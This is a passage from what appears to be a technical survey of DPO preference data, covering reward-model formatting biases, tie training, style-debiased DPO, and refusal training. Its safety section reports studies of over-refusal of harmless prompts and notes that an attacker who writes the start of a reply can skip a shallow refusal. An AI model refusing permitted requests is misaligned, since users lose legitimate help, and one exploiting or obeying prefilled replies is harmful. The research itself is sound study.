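| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All five scorers favored bold text, but they differed on emojis and links. ArmoRM, the reward model that Xiao and colleagues used for their pools of up to 400 responses, showed almost no preference for lists or emojis but chose bold text almost every time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, preferred lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX. Developers therefore have to test the scorer that will label their pairs. Removing a list can make an answer harder to read, so a preference rate somewhat above 50% may be reasonable, but 98% for bold text is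 hard to defend.

People also favored bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they didn't share its preference for emojis and links. More recent reward models may have other weaknesses, such as the mismatch with human preferences on jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

Very few examples can create a preference for lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed all pairs containing lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected response was the same text without one. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% at 0.7%. With similar pairs for bold text, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61% at 0.14% and 88% at 0.7%. Such pairs are unusually effective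 because the formatting is the only difference the model can learn from.

An audit of the whole dataset could easily miss a small number of biased pairs. If 0.7% of pairs have a list only in the chosen response and lists are otherwise balanced, $\text{Acc}_f$ rises from 0.500 to just 0.5035, well within the sampling error for 1,000 pairs. Testing the scorer on edited pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did, would reveal its bias.

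Zhang and colleagues found that policies picked up the formatting biases of the reward models that chose their training pairs. They used four of their reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of about 59,000 prompts, then trained with DPO. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even the one whose reward model was trained on data with neither feature. When they split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new responses in each, the policy was about as biased after one round of 20,000 prompts as a policy trained on all 60,000 at once, and later rounds made it more biased.

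Removing every pair that contained bold text or a list made the reward model nearly neutral toward formatting, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the model less accurate. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat comparisons and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety comparisons. A model with two outputs did better. The researchers trained one output to track formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then ignored the formatting output. This model picked bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53% of the time, while its accuracy stayed at 72.8% on difficult chat comparisons and 82.9% on safety comparisons.

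### Why a policy relies on a surface feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when DPO gives weight to a surface feature. They used the simplified policy from earlier, in which log-probability is a weighted sum of features, and assumed that implicit margins stay small. The loss on a pair is then close to

$$\log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8} = \frac{(m-2)^2}{8} + \text{constant}$$

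so training looks for weights that bring every pair's margin as close to 2 as possible. This is a least-squares problem. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and $\tilde\theta$ the change in the weights since the start of training. The solution satisfies

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

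With one intended feature $c$, such as correctness, and one surface feature $s$, such as the number of headings, the weight on the surface feature is

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

The numerator shows two ways the policy can come to rely on headings. Chosen responses may have more headings than rejected ones on average ($\mu_s \neq 0$), or the difference in headings may correlate with the difference in correctness ($\Sigma_{sc} \neq 0$). Moya and colleagues call the second route leakage.

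Suppose the chosen response is slightly more correct on average ($\mu_c = 0.2$), and the mean squared difference is 1 for both features ($\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$). The table gives the weights multiplied by β, which shows how much each feature adds to the margin.

| Headings in the pairs | $\mu_s$ | $\Sigma_{sc}$ | Weight on correctness | Weight on headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More in chosen responses, unrelated to correctness | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
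| Equal on average, related to correctness | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| More in chosen responses, related to correctness | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Slightly fewer than in the row above | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the second row, the policy learns to avoid headings even though chosen and rejected responses have the same number on average. When the chosen response is much more correct than the rejected one, it also tends to have more headings. Penalizing headings therefore lowers the margins of those pairs and raises the margins of the others, bringing them all closer to the target of 2.

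In the last row the two effects cancel, because the chosen responses have only as many extra headings as their correctness would predict. The joint-normal case described earlier had the same outcome for a scorer that rewarded thoroughness but not length. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is "generically" nonzero when either condition holds, which allows for exceptions like the one in the last row. A surface feature keeps its weight when it helps predict the label beyond what the intended features predict. This can happen because the scorer rewards the feature or because the policy's intended features capture quality incompletely.

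The solution does not depend on the number of pairs, so more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same weights. Moya and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on artificial preferences and then reversing the surface correlation in the test pairs. The network ranked about 25% of the test pairs correctly. According to a blog post on the work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, this did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

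The formula is less accurate for best-versus-worst pairs because their responses are usually easy to tell apart, and the margins soon become too large for the approximation to hold. It therefore predicts which features will gain weight better than it predicts how much they will gain.

### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features. They randomly label one response in each pair as chosen and leave the loss function unchanged.

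Random labels push a policy, on average, against a preference it already has. Suppose the policy favors the response with headings by a margin of 2. If a coin flip labels that response as better, the pair has a weight of 0.12 and pushes slightly toward headings. If it labels the other response as better, the pair has a weight of 0.88 and pushes strongly away from headings. The average is a push of 0.38 against headings. At a margin of zero, the two pushes cancel. The policy's weight on correctness gets no push at any margin, because the two responses are equally correct.

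In the formula, ties add only to $\Sigma_{ss}$, which penalizes weight on headings more heavily. In the first row of the table, if ties make up a quarter of the data and differ in headings as much as the ordinary pairs do, the weight on headings falls from 0.20 to 0.15. If their mean squared difference is five times as large, it falls to 0.075. The weight on correctness stays at 0.40 in both cases. Ties reduce the unwanted weight without removing it, so ties that differ greatly in headings are more useful to a developer.

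Moya and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on artificial hotel recommendations. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size only correlated with quality in the training data. Ties made up 30% of the data in the two runs that trained on ties.

| Training data | Usual correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
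|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in surface features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The last two runs used the same amount of data, so the contrast within the ties accounts for the ten-point difference in the final column. These percentages measure how often the policy's implicit reward ranks the better hotel first, not what the policy writes. Moya and colleagues argue that weight on a surface feature is harmless as long as the feature's correlation with quality stays the same after training. This underestimates the harm for a chat model, because a policy that favors headings will write more of them even if its users and prompts stay the same.

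### Choosing the ties

Training on a tie changes nothing if the policy is already indifferent between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the ties that would most reduce reliance on the surface feature. For the simplified policy, they derive a first-order approximation of each tie's effect, which is accurate when the tie has little weight in training. Calculating it requires gradients, an estimate of the curvature of the loss and a measure of the policy's reliance. They also give a rule that takes less computation, which keeps the ties with the widest implicit margins in either direction. If the surface differences are normally distributed and vary in the same way as in the ordinary pairs, the expected effect of a tie with margin $m$ is, under the same approximation, proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which grows steadily with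 the size of the margin.

A developer could apply the rule as follows.

1. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs alone.

2. Copy a sample of the chosen responses and change only the surface feature. For emojis or bold text, a short script can do this by deletion.

3. Compute the trained model's implicit margin between each response and its copy, and keep the pairs with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.

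4. Decide by coin flip which response in each pair counts as chosen.

5. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties together.

The main experiments again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 possible ties. On a new version of the hotel task, accuracy with the correlation reversed was 30.5% without ties. It rose to 74.6% with 500 random ties, 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the widest margins, and 95.3% with all 2,000.

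The other task was closer to real preference data. The safe response was always the chosen one, and the researchers usually inserted more blue-diamond emojis into it than into the unsafe response. With the pattern reversed, accuracy was 59.3% after training with 500 random ties and 68.4% after training with the 500 widest ties. The low-compute rule did at least as well here as the gradient-based estimate. Results for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, were similar but came from a single run.

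In the emoji task, using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs from 96.1% to 92.6%, because emojis helped predict the label in those pairs. Even with the ties, accuracy was only 75.5% when the pattern was reversed, so the model had not stopped relying on emojis.

Selection requires a second training run, and the new model should start from scratch. When the researchers continued training the first model instead, accuracy with all 2,000 hotel ties was 80.2%, compared with 95.3% from scratch, and surface details affected the implicit rewards at least as strongly as before. A developer who notices a formatting habit after DPO should therefore not expect a short extra stage of training on ties to remove it.

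### Where ties come from

A best-versus-worst recipe discards several responses per prompt, and some of them have nearly equal scores. Using these as ties can't correct the scorer's own bias. Suppose the scorer gives 0.6 points for each unit of quality and 0.4 for each heading. If two responses get the same score but one has three more headings, the other must be two units better. Training the policy to be indifferent between them teaches it to weigh headings against quality as the scorer does. The tied responses have to be equal in quality, so *Selective Tie Learning* edits one response instead of looking for two with equal scores.

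The blog post similarly concedes that ties a careful judge has approved can reduce reliance on features that fool a hasty judge, but can't correct errors that the careful judge also makes. Near-ties work almost as well as exact ones, so small errors of judgment matter little if they don't consistently favor one style.

The post also compares ties with pairs in which the better response has less of the surface feature, such as a correct answer without headings paired with a wrong one that has them. Such pairs reduce the unwanted weight more per example, but developers can build them only for features they have thought of. Ties reduce the weight on any feature that happens to differ between the two responses, though this advantage is smaller when a script makes the ties, because the script changes only the features its author specified.

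Some edits also produce pairs that aren't really ties. Deleting emojis rarely makes an answer worse, but turning the steps of a recipe into one paragraph usually does. Training a policy to be indifferent between the two versions of the recipe would remove a useful preference.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made ties for a reward model without naming any feature, by pairing responses taken from other prompts and labeling these neutral pairs as ties. Two answers about gardening, for example, are equally useless to someone who asked about taxes, whatever their formatting. The researchers also paired answers to the question with answers to other questions and marked the relevant one as chosen, so that a plain but relevant answer beat a well-formatted irrelevant one. Combining the two responses to a prompt with four from two other prompts gives 15 possible pairs: the original, eight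 that mix relevant and irrelevant responses, and six neutral ones.

This raised a Gemma-2-9B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO on the new model's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for one trained on the original model's labels.

These gains are strong evidence that the method helps, but a reward model could satisfy all the added labels by checking relevance first and still favor lists among relevant answers. *Selective Tie Learning* also notes that its theory does not cover neutral pairs. Two responses to other prompts differ in content as well as style, so a tie between them also reduces the weight on intended features.

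Developers can also change the loss to accept ties as a third kind of label. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with two extensions that give ties their own probability. On translation and summarization tasks, adding labeled ties to the data did not make the policy worse. Labeling ties at random requires no new loss, but each tie then pushes the model in the wrong direction about half the time, and only the average over many ties is reliable.

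### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Ties reduce the effect of an average difference in style but leave the difference in the data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) instead cancels the average difference by reversing the labels of some existing pairs. To teach a model new facts, Yamamoto and Kawahara trained it on synthetic documents and then asked it questions. They paired a reference answer, labeled as chosen, with the model's own answer, labeled as rejected.

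Many of the rejected answers were correct. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, roughly two-thirds agreed with the source. Those pairs differed only in style, so ordinary DPO taught the model to imitate the style of the reference answers and made its own correct answers less likely.

The method starts with a judge model that decides whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. Pairs with a wrong rejected answer keep their labels, and pairs in which both answers are correct have theirs reversed. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets a weight of

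$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 300 of 900 pairs have a wrong rejected answer. Then $p$ is 1/3 and $w$ is 1/2. At the start of training, 300 pairs push the policy toward the style of the reference answers, and the other 600 push it away with half the strength. The pushes cancel, so $\mu_s$ is zero and only the signal from the facts remains.

The cancellation depends on the style difference contributing equally to every pair's margin. This was plausible for Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, because one template shaped all the reference answers and one model wrote all the rejected ones. Their QuALITY data mixed multiple-choice and free-text answers, whose styles differ, but the method still worked because $p$ was almost the same for both, at 0.334 and 0.336. If wrong answers had been much more common in one format, a style signal would have remained within each format even though the total was zero.

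Best-versus-worst pairs don't fit this assumption, because one policy writes both responses. The chosen response may have more headings in one pair and fewer in the next, so no single weight cancels the difference in each kind of prompt. The method suits pairs whose two sides come from fixed sources with recognizable styles, like those Curci and colleagues studied.

Its clearest results are on AToKE, a set of questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year.

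| Starting model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most harm to the two models whose rejected answers were mostly right, as the explanation predicts. Each model had only one run, but the differences are large.

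The QuALITY results are weaker. Style-debiased DPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2% at the best checkpoint of the main run, while no setting of ordinary DPO exceeded 56.8%. Removing the style-only pairs instead of reversing them gave 56.1% at the same learning rate. But across three runs, the final checkpoints of style-debiased DPO averaged only 56.8%, so much of the gain depends on stopping training at the right time.

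The method also changed the models' style considerably. On AToKE, the Llama model's average answer grew from 6 words to 272, and 18% of its answers exceeded 1,000 words, mostly because it repeated one or two sentences. Reversing a pair makes the reference answer less likely, including its end marker, so in early runs the model could no longer end its answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara left that marker out of the loss, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Balancing the style signal at the start of training evidently doesn't keep it balanced later. The correction also doesn't address leakage, since $\Sigma_{sc}$ can be nonzero when $\mu_s$ is zero. Whenever the judge wrongly accepts a rejected answer, the reversed label trains the model to repeat the error.

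### Editing one response to make the other

A developer can build pairs that hardly differ in style instead of correcting for style afterwards. If the chosen response is a copy of the rejected one with a single mistake fixed, both have the same surface features, so the model does not learn to prefer any of those features from the pair.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote a response to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each response to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. The researchers compared these pairs with three other kinds built from the same prompts.

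| How the pairs were made | Shared tokens | Average edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| Two responses from the policy, ranked by a judge | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Two responses from other models, ranked by a judge | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own response over the policy's | 24.4% | 1,607 |

Of the four datasets, CLAIR produced the best policy. Training on it with a new loss that controls whether each response becomes more or less likely raised the score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65 points and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the chosen responses for the dataset in the last row of the table, so CLAIR's advantage over that dataset suggests that the closeness of the two responses matters as well as the strength of the model that writes the better one.

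However, the edits were far from minimal. The average revision was 1,108 characters away from the original, only 12% less than the distance between two separate responses from the policy. In the example D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print, the revision correctly changes the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also drops a closing question to the user and adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The instruction to be engaging can lead to additions like this. If GPT-4 Turbo makes them in most revisions, they distinguish chosen from rejected responses throughout the dataset, and the policy can learn them along with the corrections. The method also requires one call to a stronger model per pair, and that model must be able to find the mistakes.

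Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from One Another*, take the opposite approach and damage the rejected response. In their method, Delta Preference Transfer, one model writes both responses to a math problem and deliberately adds a fault to the rejected one. That response may contradict a correct line of reasoning, stop too early, or support correct reasoning with an invented outside source. The method needs no judge or reward model, and they report consistent gains in mathematical reasoning.

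Using one writer for both responses removes the differences between authors that reveal which response is preferred in pairs from two models. But deliberate faults can introduce other surface differences. A response that stops too early is shorter than its partner, so a dataset with many such pairs favors longer responses. If invented sources appear only in rejected responses, the policy may learn to avoid citing sources rather than to cite them accurately. Deliberate faults may also differ from the mistakes the policy actually makes.

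A partial remedy is to have the editor rewrite both responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did in testing reward models. Their instructions also controlled length. To make a vague answer more specific, the editor had to discuss one of its points in more depth while keeping the total length about the same. A developer can check edited pairs, like any others, by computing $\text{Acc}_f$ for every feature the editor was not told to change. A value far from 0.5 means that the edits introduced a consistent difference in that feature.

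## Refusals and safety training

Refusals separate the best response from the worst more sharply than length or formatting does. A scorer that judges safety usually ranks refusals above answers on harmful prompts, while a scorer that judges helpfulness ranks them below answers on harmless ones. Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request half of the time. A pool of five responses then contains both refusals and answers 94% of the time, and in all of those pools the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer. Guessing that the refusal won would be right for 97% of pairs, compared with 76% for guessing the longer response in the earlier length example. Ordinary prompts produce fewer pairs of a refusal and an answer because refusals are rarer there, but the refusal is always the rejected response.

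Not every scorer follows this pattern. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used five reward models and GPT-4o to score five kinds of response, from flat refusal to full compliance. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance highest on queries that looked harmful, whatever motive the user gave. Using either model to pick the best and worst responses could train a policy to comply with such queries.

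### Three rules that fit the same pairs

Suppose every prompt in a dataset is either clearly harmful or clearly ordinary. The table shows how a policy would respond under each of three rules it might learn.

| Prompt | In the dataset? | Always open with a refusal | Refuse at alarming words | Refuse harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbor? | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
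| How do I bake bread? | Yes | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| How do I kill a frozen program? | No | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| How do I read my ex's email without her noticing? | No | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |

The bread question rules out refusing everything, which a dataset of only harmful prompts would not do. Nothing in the dataset distinguishes the last two rules, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't either. To learn the difference, the policy has to be trained on prompts like those in the bottom two rows.

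In other pairs, both responses refuse or both answer. When both refuse, one can explain the problem and suggest something safe while the other is a stock sentence. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses two short system prompts to generate these two kinds of refusal. When both answer a question about which cleaning products not to mix, a careful answer names the dangerous combinations, and a careless one also explains how to produce the most gas. Such pairs teach the policy how to refuse or what to leave out of an answer, but little about when to refuse.

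A scorer may rank these responses badly. In a study of 480 people, Zheng and colleagues found that the most acceptable alternative to full compliance was partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details. The reward models they tested often ranked it lowest, so best-versus-worst selection would tend to reject it. User ratings aren't a reliable guide either, because participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. A judge could instead grade the refusal itself. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer to a response that scolds the user or refuses even safe, related requests.

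### The opening words

Training can switch a policy from complying to refusing by changing only the probabilities of the first token. Suppose the policy opens with "Sure" 99% of the time and with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 1% of the time. If training swaps those probabilities, each log-probability changes by 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the first token alone gives the pair a margin of 0.92. The policy now nearly always refuses, but when a response does start with "Sure", it may continue exactly as before. Later tokens also contribute to the loss, but the loss doesn't determine where in the response the change occurs.

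*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) called this pattern shallow safety alignment. It found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response, and that the protection quickly failed if the response began differently. For example, an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply can skip the refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. Its remedy is to train the model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

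A model may already have the information it needs to refuse partway through a harmful response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses and examined the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful content became easier to detect from this activity as the response went on. Safety training had evidently not taught the model to use that signal in deciding what to write next.

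Preference training can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting the pairs without changing how responses begin. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes DPO on refusal pairs that a small Brazilian-Portuguese model had generated itself. Training accuracy was close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The implicit margin measures only the change in probability, so a refusal that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand has become a thousand times more likely but can still be too rare to appear.

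### Alarming words

Harmful prompts also contain a lot of harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse prompts because of that wording too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful intent from training prompts and kept the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open it legally and retrieve them. A Llama-3 model trained with supervised fine-tuning to refuse harmful prompts and answer ordinary ones refused 71% of these harmless versions. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be much less like the originals.

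They then replaced the ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 harmless prompts built from the same leftover wording.

| Harmless training data | Grade-school math problems refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | Attacks that succeeded (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Alpaca, about 22,000 examples | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| Matched prompts, 248 examples | 1% | 59% | 8% |

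OR-Bench consists of prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't. Training on the matched data gave far better results with about a ninetieth of the examples, though a few more attacks succeeded and the model still refused over half of the OR-Bench prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a reason why such refusals are hard to prevent. It found that during safety training, the model's internal similarity between toxic prompts and merely toxic-sounding ones was particularly high, so an update on one kind also affected the other.

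The wording of the refusal also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts, and varied only the responses to the harmful prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Response to harmful prompts in training | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
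| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then a reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% |

Opening the responses to harmful prompts with a polite greeting did nearly as much damage as opening them with a stock refusal, so the problem is largely that these responses all start with the same words. A model can easily learn to associate a fixed opening with a superficial cue, such as a word in the prompt. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as photography questions, down from 88%. When they instead added the refusal to responses whose prompts contained other words, the model still answered 88% to 90%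 of the harmless shooting questions.

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, but neither cue depends on that method. Best-versus-worst pairs would contain both cues if the chosen refusals all began the same way and only harmful prompts contained alarming words.

### Who writes the refusal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of chosen refusals for Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They first paired refusals from a human-written collection with the model's own responses as rejected. This made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. They then used a system prompt to make the model write the chosen refusals itself. This avoided both problems, and they adopted the method.

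The paper attributes the difference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, so DPO had to move the model further to favor them. The gradient is consistent with this explanation. When training raises a token's log-probability, it pushes the token's score up in proportion to one minus its current probability, so a token at 1% gets about ten times the push of a token at 90%.

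The example in the Index report suggests another explanation: the content of the refusals may matter, not just who wrote them. The human-written response to a question about making a computer virus contains only an apology and an invitation to ask something else, so it would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal mentions computer viruses. In Kim and Kim's experiment, where the same model prepared all the responses, naming the request reduced false refusals. The Index report gives no refusal rates for the two methods, so the size of the effect is unknown, and its comparison doesn't separate authorship from content.

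Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *More is Less*. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, building the response pairs in several ways. The table shows the share of responses to 100 harmful AdvBench requests that GPT-4o gave its worst safety rating.

| Chosen / rejected | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
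| GPT-4o / the policy | 56% | 66% | 52% |
| Larger open models / the policy | 50% | 68% | 62% |
| Dataset's preferred response / the policy | 64% | 68% | 56% |
| Best / worst from six small models | 26% | 40% | 17% |
| Best / worst from 11 models | 30% | 39% | 5% |
| Best / worst from the policy alone | 16% | 29% | 3% |

The last row is ordinary best-versus-worst selection, which gave the lowest rate for all six models. All the methods performed about equally well on general benchmarks.

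Wang and colleagues blame surface cues. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the policy's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. When both responses came from the policy, they overlapped much more. Across models and datasets, safety was best when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well, and worse when it could separate them almost perfectly or hardly at all. The researchers couldn't identify the cue. For one mixed-source dataset, the success rate was 51%. It was 49% after they matched average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched relevance. With 100 test prompts, only the formatting result is even suggestive, and the rate rose when it should have fallen if formatting were the cue.

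The labels may explain much of the difference. In the top three rows of the table, the policy's response was always labeled as rejected, without a scorer checking whether it was unsafe. The policies had already had safety training, so some of those rejected responses were probably good refusals. Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, described earlier, showed how much harm DPO can do when many of the rejected answers are right. In the bottom three rows, a scorer labeled the pairs, and all three results were much better. Comparing those three rows with each other therefore gives the cleanest evidence about the effect of the responses' source, and it favors the policy's own responses by a smaller margin.

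The models trained on their own responses learned to do more than repeat a stock refusal. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By that measure, 66% of attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded after it was trained on its own best and worst responses, but GPT-4o gave only 10% of the responses its worst rating. Many responses evidently avoided serious harm without using a listed phrase. However, the safety tests included no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the safest models also refused too much.

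### Over-refusal after preference training

Three studies from 2026 measured refusals before and after DPO, and whether refusals rose or fell depended on the pairs. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built harmful prompts from templates in 44 languages and made a harmless version of each by filling the same template with harmless words. They fine-tuned several models on refusals and helpful answers, then trained them with DPO on pairs sampled from the fine-tuned model. The table gives percentages for the original model, after fine-tuning, and after DPO.

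| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless twins refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

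DPO reduced refusals of the harmless twins for all four models while keeping harmful answers rare. On OR-Bench, whose prompts don't come from these templates, refusals rose for two of the four, so part of what the models learned may be how to handle the templates. Both tests have imperfect labels. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts are harmful, and safety experts agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked in the new dataset.

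*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a larger improvement in Hausa. After fine-tuning on the smaller of two datasets, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The paper attributes this to the contrast between preferred refusals and dispreferred compliance. That contrast would explain why the model refused harmful prompts, but not, by itself, why it refused fewer harmless ones.

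Ordinary helpfulness pairs can have the reverse effect and weaken refusals of harmful requests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs to train versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that had already learned to refuse during fine-tuning. Refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 32 percentage points in a version whose last pretraining text came from the web (12 points on AdvBench and 52 on the harmful half of XSTest), and by an average of 24 points in a version whose last pretraining text concerned safety. We would expect some loss if the helpfulness pairs put refusals on the rejected side, but the study did not test whether that was the cause.

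### When both responses are refusals

Making the two responses as similar as possible, as the results so far might suggest, can worsen DPO's tendency, noted earlier, to make both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but it can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word answer, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

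The cause is how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and every token in the vocabulary has its own list. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists. For a one-token pair, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction given by subtracting the rejected token's list from the chosen token's list. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share and leaves their differences. The score of any other token whose list matches those differences also rises.

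For example, suppose each word has two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how mild. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), which points toward milder, less negative words. Adding this difference to the hidden embedding leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 5 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.24, almost 0 and 0.76. The loss falls because "No" is now much more likely relative to "Never", but the model now usually answers "Yes".

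Longer responses add a dependence on the hidden embeddings at every position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

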